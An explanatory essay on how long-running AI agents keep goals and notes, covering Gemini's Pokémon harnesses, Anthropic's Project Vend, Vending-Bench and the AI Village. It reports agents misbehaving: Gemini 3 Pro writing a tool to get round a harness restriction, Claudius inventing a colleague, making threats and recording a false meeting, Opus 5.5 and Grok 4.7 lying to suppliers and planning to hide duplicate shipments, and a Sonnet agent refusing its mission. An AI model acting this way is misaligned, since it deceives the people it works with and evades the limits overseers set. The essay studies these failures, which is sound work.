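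Other models had the same weakness. In *Research Notes*, an anonymous experimenter reports that OpenAI's o3 misjudged the position of three Poké Balls in the first laboratory by a couple of tiles, then wandered around the spot for hundreds of actions, although the screen plainly showed nothing there. Gemini 2.5 Pro also trusted mistakes in its history over what it could see, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was somewhat better at noticing when an earlier statement was nonsense. The experimenter thought o3 remembered its context best of the three, and that this made the problem worse because it remembered its mistakes too. A critic like Guidance Gemini helped on balance, but it sometimes repeated a false belief from the main conversation.

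For the second run, Zhang told Gemini to act as a player new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. The instruction seems to have partly worked, since Gemini avoided several of its earlier confusions with other games. Google suspects that the instruction also kept Gemini from using correct knowledge in a few critical places. Three weeks into the second run, Zhang's page still described Guidance Gemini's walkthroughs as coming from training, so they could apparently still give the player remembered facts, right or wrong.

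### Yellow Legacy: Gemini writes its own instructions

For his next project, Zhang chose Yellow Legacy, a fan-made revision of Pokémon Yellow, and set it to hard mode. He replaced Gemini's specialised helpers with general tools that let it edit a notepad, write and run code, save programs as new tools, and define helper agents by writing their prompts. Gemini's notes therefore included instructions for other copies of the model and programs for the harness to run.

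Gemini used these tools throughout the game. In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues, including co-lead author Zhang, counted how often Gemini created, changed and deleted tools and helpers. It never settled on a finished set. Most of the changes were to a few components for navigation and battles, which it repeatedly revised and sometimes rewrote from scratch.

The hardest part was the end of the game, where the player has to defeat the Elite Four in a fixed order and then the champion. Gemini won in August 2025 after restarting this series of battles many times. The published tally lists 18 to 20 attempts against each member of the Elite Four and four against the champion, the last of them successful. These numbers cannot all be exact, because the tally lists more attempts against Bruno (20) than against Lorelei (18), whom the player must beat to reach him.

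Between attempts, Gemini rewrote the prompt of a helper that chose its moves in battle. Karten and colleagues compared 14 versions of this prompt from a period of about 22,000 turns. The earliest was a long chain of checks, each of which could veto a move. Gemini added another veto for opponents at a much higher level, and within eleven turns it had cut the whole prompt to a minimal version. It then built the prompt up again with rules about the opponent's health, the text on the screen and the opponent's probable next move. About 4,000 turns before the end of the period, it created a "master" helper that called on five separate checks.

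This is a good example of work that accumulates, because after a loss Gemini could put what it had learned into the prompt and start the next attempt from there. It is less clear that the later versions of the prompt were better. Karten and colleagues measured how complicated each version was but not how well it worked in battle. Their evidence of quality is the eventual victory, which could also have come from a stronger team or a lucky fourth battle with the champion. Repeated rewriting can make lessons worse, as it did in the puzzle experiment with GPT-5.4.

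### The Power Plant loop

The same run contains one of the best-documented loops in any of these projects. On 29 August 2025, Gemini decided to travel to the Power Plant, a building off one of the game's roads. It planned to use Fly, a move that carries the player to a town of their choice. Fly cannot reach the Power Plant, but Gemini's plan did not account for this.

It first had trouble with the menus, where it kept moving the cursor past the Pokémon it wanted to select. To avoid this, it deleted an old menu tool and wrote a new one called `fly_menu_navigator`, which was supposed to work out the right button and press it automatically. It also added an instruction to its permanent notes:

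- "I must use the fly_menu_navigator tool as intended and trust its output."

In the rest of the note, Gemini criticised itself for continuing to use the old tool after writing the new one, which it described as a failure to use a new tool immediately. The lesson was sensible, but Gemini had not yet seen the new tool work.

The tool never ran, because Gemini called it incorrectly. Each of Gemini's replies had one field for buttons and another for tools. To run a tool that pressed buttons by itself, Gemini had to write "tool" in the button field. It wrote "Down" instead, reasoning that it needed to move down the list of towns. The harness then ignored the tool request and pressed Down. The cursor moved as Gemini expected, so Gemini concluded that the tool had run and had chosen Down as the best button.

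Gemini made this same call 842 times. The harness required it to review its own performance periodically, and one review late in the loop included an item on untested assumptions and confirmation bias. There, Gemini correctly wrote that it had only assumed the Power Plant was a destination for Fly, and it planned to test this by continuing through the menu with the tool. It did not question whether the tool was running, a belief that the note kept it from doubting.

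After 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, the cursor was on Lavender Town, where Gemini had started. This time Gemini reasoned that it had seen every destination and that the Power Plant was not among them. It closed the menu, walked north to Route 10 and continued on foot. Karten and colleagues do not explain why this took so long. The list has only about a dozen towns, so 842 presses should have taken the cursor round it many times. Gemini may not have kept track of which towns it had already seen.

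Gemini remembered its destination throughout, and it found another way there as soon as it ruled out flying. The problem was its method, which the note made harder to question. Hu later dealt with a similar loop by telling a model that its notes were its own past guesses, the opposite of what Gemini had told itself. The loop also fits a pattern that Karten and colleagues found in Gemini's other long delays. Gemini created most of its new tools within the first 50 to 200 turns of a problem. Once it had been stuck for more than 500 turns, it stopped creating them and repeated what it was already doing.

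### Two Gemini models play Crystal

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Zhang tried it in his harness and wrote up his first impressions. The next day, he started a race in Pokémon Crystal between the new model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Both models had the same tools and could write the same kinds of notes.

According to Karten and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro and with about 60% fewer tokens. The models differed most in a lighthouse with pits in its floors. Gemini 3 Pro avoided the pits as dangerous until it had tried everything safer, then stepped into one, which was the way through. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck on a series of wrong assumptions and spent 16,403 turns before obtaining the Fog Badge.

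Gemini 3 Pro finished the game in 17 days, winning all 16 badges and defeating Red, a hidden final opponent, according to a summary of Zhang's results in Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges by then. It would have needed an estimated 69 days and 15 billion tokens to finish, compared with 1.9 billion tokens for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro won the seven-hour final battle with a multi-stage plan it named "Operation Zombie Phoenix".

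The newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, was better at dropping a false belief when the game contradicted it. In the eighth gym, where the player pushes boulders into holes, it got stuck in a loop because the data from the game's memory did not show which boulders had already fallen. It broke out of the loop when it looked at the screenshot and saw that they were gone. It also worked around a restriction in the harness. Zhang had blocked certain complicated button sequences, which Gemini wanted to use to rename its Pokémon. Gemini discovered that a tool could press them, so it wrote one called `press_sequence`.

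Gemini still acted on unchecked guesses. It lost hours on the game's radio because it assumed that the left and right buttons changed the station, when it had to use up and down. A switch puzzle under Goldenrod City took days. Gemini listed the possible combinations in a table in its notepad, but it had not talked to a character who would have given it the missing hint after a battle. As with Claude Opus 4.5 and the tree outside the gym, good notes were little help without the key fact.

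The two models shared a harness, so the race is good evidence that the model itself made a large difference. Zhang had also developed the harness around Gemini 2.5 Pro, which should have favoured the older model if anything. But each model played only once, and chance can speed up or delay an agent by days in these games.

### Did the harness supply the persistence?

Critics objected early on that Zhang's harness accounted for much of Gemini's progress. In April 2025, Google employees promoted a chart showing that Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude in about a third as many actions. But Gemini had a map that filled in automatically and a helper that could plan a route to any place it had explored, while Claude's navigator could plan routes only within the current screen. An agent that can cross a maze in two turns is also less likely to lose track of its goal. Zhang asked people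 not to treat the project as a benchmark. *Research Notes* ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in nearly the same harness and reported that Gemini did not seem meaningfully better.

The objection also applies to the people around the agent. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that human developers had to fix recurring faults between runs, including unchecked assumptions, incomplete tool calls and Gemini's difficulty pursuing several goals at once. Even after Gemini began to write its own tools, people watching the stream kept editing the system prompt and the built-in tools. Gemini began Yellow Legacy with no memory of the months it had spent on Blue, so some of the continuity between the games came from Zhang, who built what he had learned into the next harness.

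In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps. Gemini had needed more than 100,000 actions for its first completion of Blue. Viewers later put GPT-5.1's time for Crystal at 108 hours and Gemini 3 Pro's at about 424. These results are hard to compare because the models used different harnesses, and hours also depend on how fast a model responds. A full comparison would be expensive, and the developers of the three main streams each get free tokens for only one company's models.

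Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) cite these runs in *The PokeAgent Challenge* as examples of results that nobody can compare. They built a shared test from the opening of Pokémon Emerald, up to the first gym leader, and ran five leading models on it in the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about two hours and 24 minutes, compared with one hour and 22 minutes for an average human player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed the route every time, but its times ranged from six and a half to nearly 21 hours, a factor of about three.

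The same tests also support the critics. Without a harness, leading models completed practically none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. General programming agents such as Claude Code and Gemini's command-line tool did not do well either, even though they used models that succeeded in the specialised harness. They misjudged how far they had got and lost their place in the order of objectives. In a public competition on the same route, the winning team used no language model during play. It had used one beforehand to divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each, and then trained neural networks to carry them out. The resulting system finished in 40 minutes. For a known route, then, people can build the full sequence of goals into a system beforehand, and it needs no notes to follow them.

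The best reply to the critics comes from tests of stronger models in weaker harnesses. In *Continual Harness*, Karten and colleagues experimented with a harness that revises itself. As a baseline, they ran the Gemini 3 models on Emerald with only screenshots, a text map of the area around the character and a general prompt. The models had no stored notes, helpers or tools of their own. Each run lasted 24 hours and was measured against 31 milestones, up to the third gym. The typical run with the Pro model reached 98% of the milestones, compared with 77% for Flash and 20% for Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three. Human repairs cannot explain these differences, because all three models had the same bare harness and nobody improved it during the runs.

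A small amount of help is the most likely reason that this result is so far above the near-zero scores of models that played the same game with no harness. The bare harness showed the model which nearby tiles it could walk on, the information that Gemini and Claude had most trouble reading from the screen. It also prompted the model again after every action, and the game saved the model's badges, items and position. With that support, Gemini 3 Pro got through three gyms, apparently without needing a separate store of notes or someone to correct its plans, though a whole game is several times longer.

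Claude Fable 5's completion of FireRed from screenshots alone supports the same conclusion, since Anthropic removed even the map. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* compares it with VideoGameBench, an academic test that also has models play from raw screenshots, where the best models had completed 0.48% of the games on average and less than 1% of Pokémon Crystal.

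## Claude runs a small shop: Project Vend and Vending-Bench

In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad where customers paid. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents for safety, and called the experiment Project Vend. Andon Labs had published a simulated version, Vending-Bench, that February. A shop tests an agent's purpose differently from a Pokémon game because it has no ending to work towards, and its customers can write to the agent and talk it into things.

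### The goal, the tools and the notes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the prompt that set Claude's standing goal. According to the prompt, Claude owned a vending machine, had to make a profit by stocking it with popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Staff called the agent Claudius to distinguish it from other uses of Claude.

Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and Andon Labs, which restocked the shop on request for an hourly fee. Claudius did not know that Andon Labs was also acting as the wholesalers.

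A month of orders, payments and conversations would not have fitted in the context window, so Claudius also had tools for keeping notes. It used them to record information such as the shop's current balances and projected cash flow. Unlike most notes from the Pokémon games, such as the location of a cave wall, these need frequent updating because the shop's balance changes with every sale.

### Losses and discounts

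The shop lost money. The steepest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others began to order metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without researching them and sold the cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It was better at finding suppliers for unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful items.

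Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it gave some items away free. One employee questioned whether a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made sense when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again.

Anthropic does not report whether Claudius wrote this plan in its notes. If Claudius did not, it may have lost the decision when the conversation left its context. But forgetting is probably not the whole explanation, because agents in later Andon Labs shops gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. Anthropic suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. In each conversation, a customer was asking for a discount and nobody was arguing against it,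 so this willingness could outweigh the standing goal of making a profit.

### The meeting with security that never took place

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius reacted with irritation and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". That night, still defending the conversation, it claimed to have gone in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons.

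The next morning, Claudius said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything, Claudius became alarmed about its identity and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius eventually noticed that it was 1 April. It then described a meeting with Anthropic security in its notes, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a real person. Neither the meeting nor the joke had happened. Claudius gave the baffled employees the same explanation, stopped claiming to be a person and went back to running the shop.

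The false entry let Claudius stop claiming to be a person without treating the claim as its own mistake. Its recent history was full of such claims, while employees were telling it, correctly, that it was a language model. If someone had tampered with it as a joke, that would explain why it had made the claims even though the employees were right, and it no longer had a reason to defend them. Because the explanation was in its notes, Claudius could also find it again after the conversation had left its context.

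In the Pokémon runs, false entries kept agents stuck, and the worst cases became context poisoning. Claudius's false entry about the meeting coincided with a recovery but may not have caused it. Claudius had noticed the date before the entry appeared, so it may already have been about to drop the claim. The employees' objections may also have been enough. Anthropic writes that it does not fully understand how the episode began or ended, and nobody could rerun it without the entry. A true note recording that Claudius was a language model and had invented Sarah would presumably have worked as well.

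The entry was also unlikely to be corrected, because nothing in the daily running of a shop would contradict a record of a past meeting, whereas anyone who opened the refrigerator could notice a wrong stock count. The entry could have done harm later, since an agent that believes its owners alter its beliefs for fun has a reason to distrust them, but Anthropic describes no such effect. Some distrust would have been justified, because the experimenters had told Claudius that it was emailing customers when it was using Slack.

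### Seven machines by August 2025

Andon Labs later installed machines at other companies and described them in its *Safety Report August 2025*. Seven machines, run by agents on six different models, had sold more than $14,000 worth of goods. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, started a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost a dollar, including special orders. It agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price, and sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. A customer had also asked it to include scores for trust and business in every message, and Andon Labs thought the agent was trying harder to raise these scores than to make a profit. This is a simple form of drift, in which a customer's goal displaced the shop owners' goal.

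The agent changed course when someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable. It calculated that its promises would cost about $493,000 against revenue of $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance, and then cancelled orders. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal could balance the constant flow of requests. The goal may already have been in the agent's prompt, as it was in the first shop, but it seems to have had more effect when a person brought it up in the conversation.

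The harness also sent each agent a daily message asking it to reflect on its goals and actions. The agents could write private notes, which they were supposed to believe nobody else would see, but Andon Labs monitored the notes to learn what the agents were trying to do. The company reported no case of an agent refusing maintenance or a shutdown, but it found that some agents' language grew more extreme as they reread their own messages and each other's. In one deployment, an agent acting as chief executive was waiting for staff to handle some refunds. After about half an hour without an answer, it was describing a nuclear apocalypse in the payment system. It also created many notes and tasks in the same style that were practically meaningless as records.

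### The second phase at Anthropic

By December 2025, the office shop was doing much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, shows that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The business had machines in San Francisco, New York and London. In this phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and its harness had changed substantially.

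After several changes, Claudius no longer had to rely on its own notes for basic facts. It got sales software for tracking customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. Its inventory always showed what it had paid for each item, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. It could also set itself reminders and collect payment before ordering. As with the map in Gemini's Pokémon harness, the software kept the record and showed it to the agent.

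Anthropic says a new set of procedures was among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the prompt required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. Its quotes became higher and its delivery estimates longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such checklists to an institutional memory that helps employees avoid common mistakes. In the first phase, Claudius broke its own resolution about discounts within days. People wrote the new procedures and put them in the prompt, so Claudius could not let them lapse by forgetting them.

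Anthropic also added a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets for Claudius and approve its financial decisions, but it was less useful. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. However, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so the shop lost money in other ways. Anthropic points out that both agents used the same model and shared many of its blind spots. The copies of Claude and Gemini that criticised play in Pokémon had the same weakness. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". One message listed 27 notes about the journey among the night's achievements. More forceful prompts eventually stopped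 most of this.

It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept adjusting the harness while it switched models, and its employees were growing tired of asking for discounts. Claudius remained easy to fool. One employee persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted to name the new chief executive "Big Dawg", then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir, an employee, had been elected to run the business, and the organisers had to restore Cash to the job. Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters there manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the machine went bankrupt.

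### Later shops

In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring". He said that after a year, he doubted humans could do much better. He gave no figures, and his company promotes the idea of AI-run businesses.

A friendly office is also an easy market, with hundreds of curious customers a few steps away. Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a street shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent. A visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers there and a business that was losing money fast, according to a September 2026 Slashdot post. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has agents think up and run their own businesses. The first businesses listed on its page had made at most four sales each, and all had lost money. These agents had to find a product that strangers wanted,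 so their losses don't show that they forgot what they were doing.

### Vending-Bench: the first results

The office shop ran only once, with people stepping in whenever something went wrong. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) ran each model five times in the same simulated business. It tested models from early 2025 or earlier, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, so the results are dated, but it remains one of the few studies to test whether memory limits explain why an agent's behavior breaks down over time.

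The agent began with $500 and paid $2 a day for its vending machine. It searched for products and ordered them by email from simulated wholesalers. At its request, a second agent, standing in for a human helper, stocked the machine and set prices. A formula calculated customers' purchases from price, variety, weather and the day of the week. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent could not pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

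At each step, the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Older text dropped out without a summary, and the agent had to decide for itself what to write down beforehand. It had three places for notes:

- A scratchpad held free text.
- A key-value store filed each entry under a label, so that the agent could look up a supplier's address, for example, by name.
- A searchable store, called a vector database, found entries whose meaning was close to that of a query.

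Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on average, finishing with cash and stock worth $2,218. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. Sonnet's results varied widely across its five runs. The combined value of its cash and stock grew in three of them, but only one run ended with more cash than the original $500. In at least one run, it sold nothing.

The good runs did not depend much on rereading notes. Every day, Sonnet wrote a long summary in the scratchpad covering its sales, its stock and whether the day had gone well, but it never retrieved any of these summaries. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped the model think. The human player used the scratchpad more sparingly, to save email addresses and account numbers for later.

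### How the runs collapsed

Most collapses started when the agent made the small mistake of assuming that an order had already arrived. A supplier confirmed the order and gave a delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent asked its helper to stock the machine, but the goods came only later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent could have waited for the email announcing the delivery, or checked again that evening, but it looked for a bigger problem to explain the error.

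In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misremembered the rules. It thought the business would fail after ten days without sales, but the actual condition was ten days without paying the $2 daily fee. It wrote to imaginary executives and declared the business closed, then noticed that it was still paying the fee and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Whenever the agent stopped using its tools, the harness sent an automatic message telling it to continue its mission. Sonnet refused, answering that the business was dead and no mission existed.

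These reminders had no effect, although a reminder of the goal did help in Andon Labs' real shops. The content of the reminders may explain the difference. The person who asked about the Happy Hour raised a specific problem that the agent could check. The automatic message only repeated that there was a mission, after the agent had already concluded that there was none. The message did not mention that the goods had probably arrived by then.

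Other models failed differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived after it last checked. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in sentences instead of making them, and did nothing for about 1,300 messages. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of useless replies. It reread an old email, noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to stock the machine, tried again, and made some sales.

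### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson tested two explanations. If the growing context confused the models, they should have failed while it was filling up. The researchers therefore compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000 tokens were full. Some of the results were:

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Context full (day) |
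|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |

Across all nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full, while Haiku stopped long before its context filled. A lengthening context is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause.

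The correlation does not rule out forgetting, though. Old text begins to disappear only when the context is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. The researchers also list forgotten orders among the causes of failure. And the correlation rests on only nine averages, each from a handful of runs with very uneven results.

In a second, more direct test of forgetting, the researchers ran GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of retained history. The agents with more history did worse, which suggests that losing old information wasn't the main cause of failure. They used their note-taking tools about equally often in all three versions. Google similarly observed that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to repeat old actions when its context grew long. The test used one small model and five runs per setting, so its result is only suggestive, but it fits the collapses,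 since an agent that has just written twenty emails about an emergency gains little from being able to read them all.

### Vending-Bench 2

The current version of the test is harder and lasts a full simulated year. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may now cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. The agents have better tools for notes and reminders, and the prompt states the goal more precisely: only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, gives the context limit as about 69,000 tokens, after which the harness automatically trims old text, so the agent still has to get through most of the year without its full history.

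Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported these average balances in September 2026, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, all from a start of $500:

| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

These sums are not comparable with those from the first version, because the rules and the length of a run have changed, but the models' behaviour is easier to compare. In 2025, every model used its tools less as time went on and, on average, stopped selling before the end. According to Andon Labs, the best models now use their tools at a steady rate all year. However, Epoch AI, a research group, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times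 the best model's result.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better notes, because the best models also negotiate lower prices and find better suppliers. The earlier test that varied the amount of history has no published equivalent for *Vending-Bench 2*. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark for vending businesses, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

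Some of the newer agents try too hard to make money. The office shopkeepers gave money away to please their customers, but Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 refuse refunds in the simulation and lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it invented one on purpose, so these cases are not lapses of memory. Grok 4.7 also wrote in its notes, as a policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments. People had told it to make money, but it chose this method itself, and the note allowed it to keep using the method after the original reasoning had left its context.

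Claude Fable 5.2, tested in November 2026, came only twelfth. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the model recalled the original Vending-Bench paper, including that each product had a set base level of sales and sensitivity to price. Like the Claude and Gemini models that remembered Pokémon guides, it had knowledge from training that was not in its notes. This time the knowledge was correct but did not help. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

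## The AI Village: notes that outlast each goal

In the AI Village, people give the agents a new goal every week or every few weeks, whereas an agent that plays Pokémon or runs a shop has one goal from start to finish. Each Village agent keeps its notes when the goal changes, so an agent that is raising money for charity may begin a session by reading what it wrote during a chess tournament months earlier.

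AI Digest, a research initiative that follows what AI can do, runs the Village. Its organiser Adam Binksmith dates the start to 1 April 2025, while AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* counts the days from 2 April. The idea came from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming what they did. At first, four agents ran for two hours each weekday, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. By August 2026, the AI Village team was running 27 agents, each on a different model, and they now work from nine to five.

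Every agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account and an account on GitHub, where the agents store most of their projects. They talk to each other in a group chat. From April to December 2025 they worked on 16 goals, including selling merchandise, running an experiment on human volunteers and reducing global poverty "as much as you can".

In the first months, anyone watching could write in the chat. Viewers helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. The organisers closed the chat to the public in the summer of 2025. Since then, according to Binksmith, they have typically sent one message to start a goal and one to four more during the week. If the agents badly misread a goal, the organisers sometimes correct them and sometimes wait to see how far they will stray. So when an agent returns to its goal, somebody may have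 just told it to.

### The rules for notes

After about 40 actions, such as clicks or chat messages, the harness prompts the agent to consolidate. When the agent does so, the harness adds the agent's entry to the end of the notes and starts a new session. There the agent sees its notes, recent chat messages and a little of what it last did on its computer.

When the notes exceed a maximum length, the agent has to rewrite them to be shorter. The organisers ask it to keep as much as it can, and the harness rejects a rewrite that is too short. The minimum is 7,500 characters, somewhat over a thousand words, according to a message from Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced in AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026). The harness had rejected that agent's attempt to cut about 13,500 characters to 4,000. The minimum applies only to rewrites, so an ordinary entry can be as short as the agent likes.

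This rule protects against the sudden collapse of accumulated notes that *Agentic Context Engineering* describes, but it doesn't control which details an agent keeps. Kozobarich describes the usual loss in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. During a session, an agent that doubts its own claim can check its log of actions. After several rewrites of its notes, it may have only a line such as "I checked the document thoroughly", with no record of what it checked or how sure it was. Claude Opus 4.5 described its own notes similarly: "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle."

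A rewrite can also change the reason for a rule while leaving the rule in place. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that on some social networks for AI agents, the Village's agents were mostly talking to themselves in circles. It listed these discussions in its notes so that it would stop posting there. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that after the agent compressed its notes, the list's stated purpose was to protect it from "context collapse within the simulation", as if reading the discussions could damage its mind. The false reason probably did little harm, since avoiding the discussions was still sensible, but it would have made it harder for the agent to decide when it could safely return to one of them.

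An agent can also search past chats by asking a question about a range of dates, which another model answers after reading the full chat transcript from that period. The transcript may not help with things the agent did on its computer but never mentioned in the chat. The agent also has to suspect that something is missing. If it has forgotten its Twitter account, for example, it has no reason to search for it.

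### Who supplies the goal

Agents see each goal in the system prompt and in the organisers' chat announcement, and they usually copy it into their notes too. AI Digest's profile *GPT-5.5* (2026) shows that agent's notes from 20 November 2026. They start with the agent's name and email address, then give the goal the organisers had set nine days earlier, which was a live census of the world's AI agents. The notes then name the two agents in charge, whose assignments GPT-5.5 was to obey, and give its working hours.

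If GPT-5.5 resumed the census after a consolidation, it could have read about the census in three places. The Village is therefore weak evidence that an agent can hold on to an aim that nobody restates. It is better evidence that notes preserve other things from week to week, such as accounts, unfinished projects, habits and agreements between agents. In May 2026, for instance, the organisers asked the agents to fine-tune a model to be their leader. One agent wrote in its notes, which AI Digest has published, that the team had agreed unanimously to keep the latest version of the leader and to "follow my direction for the next goal".

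The agents have also chosen goals themselves. After their first fundraiser, they had a few free days and decided to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. The organisers adopted this as the official goal, so the reminder in the prompt could then keep the agents working on it. The agents lost many hours to a contact list that o3 had invented, but a month later they held an event in a San Francisco park, and 23 people came.

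In July 2025, the agents gave a better example of continuing to pursue an aim after the instruction had ended. They had spent three weeks competing to sell merchandise, and after the contest the organisers had told them to do whatever they preferred. According to AI Digest's timeline, they found that their T-shirts were on sale in only one size each and spent two days trying to fix this, though nobody had asked them to. The reminder about the contest was gone, but their notes presumably still described the shops, and the faulty listings were still online.

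### A day spent on memory

On 25 May 2026, the organisers gave the agents a one-day goal, "Improve your memory!" Shoshannah Tekofsky, who runs the Village with Binksmith, explained the rules for notes and told the agents they could not change the harness. She suggested they read about the state of the art and recall when their notes had worked or failed. They could also store things elsewhere, but she warned they would have to remember to use them.

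AI Digest's account of the day is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled as possibly inaccurate. It also reproduces Tekofsky's instructions and several of the agents' messages, which are firmer evidence. Most agents moved the details into files on GitHub and planned to keep only a short text in their notes pointing to those files. They compared this text to a computer's bootloader, the small program that starts a larger one.

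The summary's claim that Opus 4.5 shrank its notes by 93% and Sonnet 4.5 by 95% is doubtful. The summary gives the old lengths as "7k" and "18k" without a unit and the new ones in words, so the percentages may compare characters with words. Opus 4.5's new text had about 500 words, and the harness would have rejected a rewrite that short. The agents were also chatting all day and had all just received the same advice to research existing methods, so the summary's claim that they arrived at nearly identical designs independently is also doubtful.

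The most useful idea came from Claude Opus 4.7, which looked back at the previous goal, running a YouTube channel. Its notes had worked well for keeping track of unfinished jobs. They had failed to prevent mistakes. One entry told it to scan recent events for its own messages before sending another, but it had not done so, and it sent the same feedback to another agent twice. It concluded:

- "rules in memory don't run themselves"

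Agents don't always explain their own behaviour reliably, but this explanation fits Claudius's short-lived resolution about discount codes. An agent that reads a rule at the start of a session may not apply it 30 actions later.

Opus 4.7 proposed turning such rules into steps it would carry out at fixed points. It chose seven rules to read every session, each worded as a command, and moved the stories behind them to a second file. It also wrote tests for whether it could find what it had stored, and these caught defects. GPT-5.5 wrote a script, `pre_send_chat.py`, that blocked duplicate messages by making the agent fill in four fields before posting. Other agents built similar checks.

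The agents could not make the harness call the script, so each agent still had to remember to run it before every message. An instruction to run one command at a specific point is probably easier to follow than a general principle, but nobody has reported whether the agents sent fewer duplicate messages afterwards.

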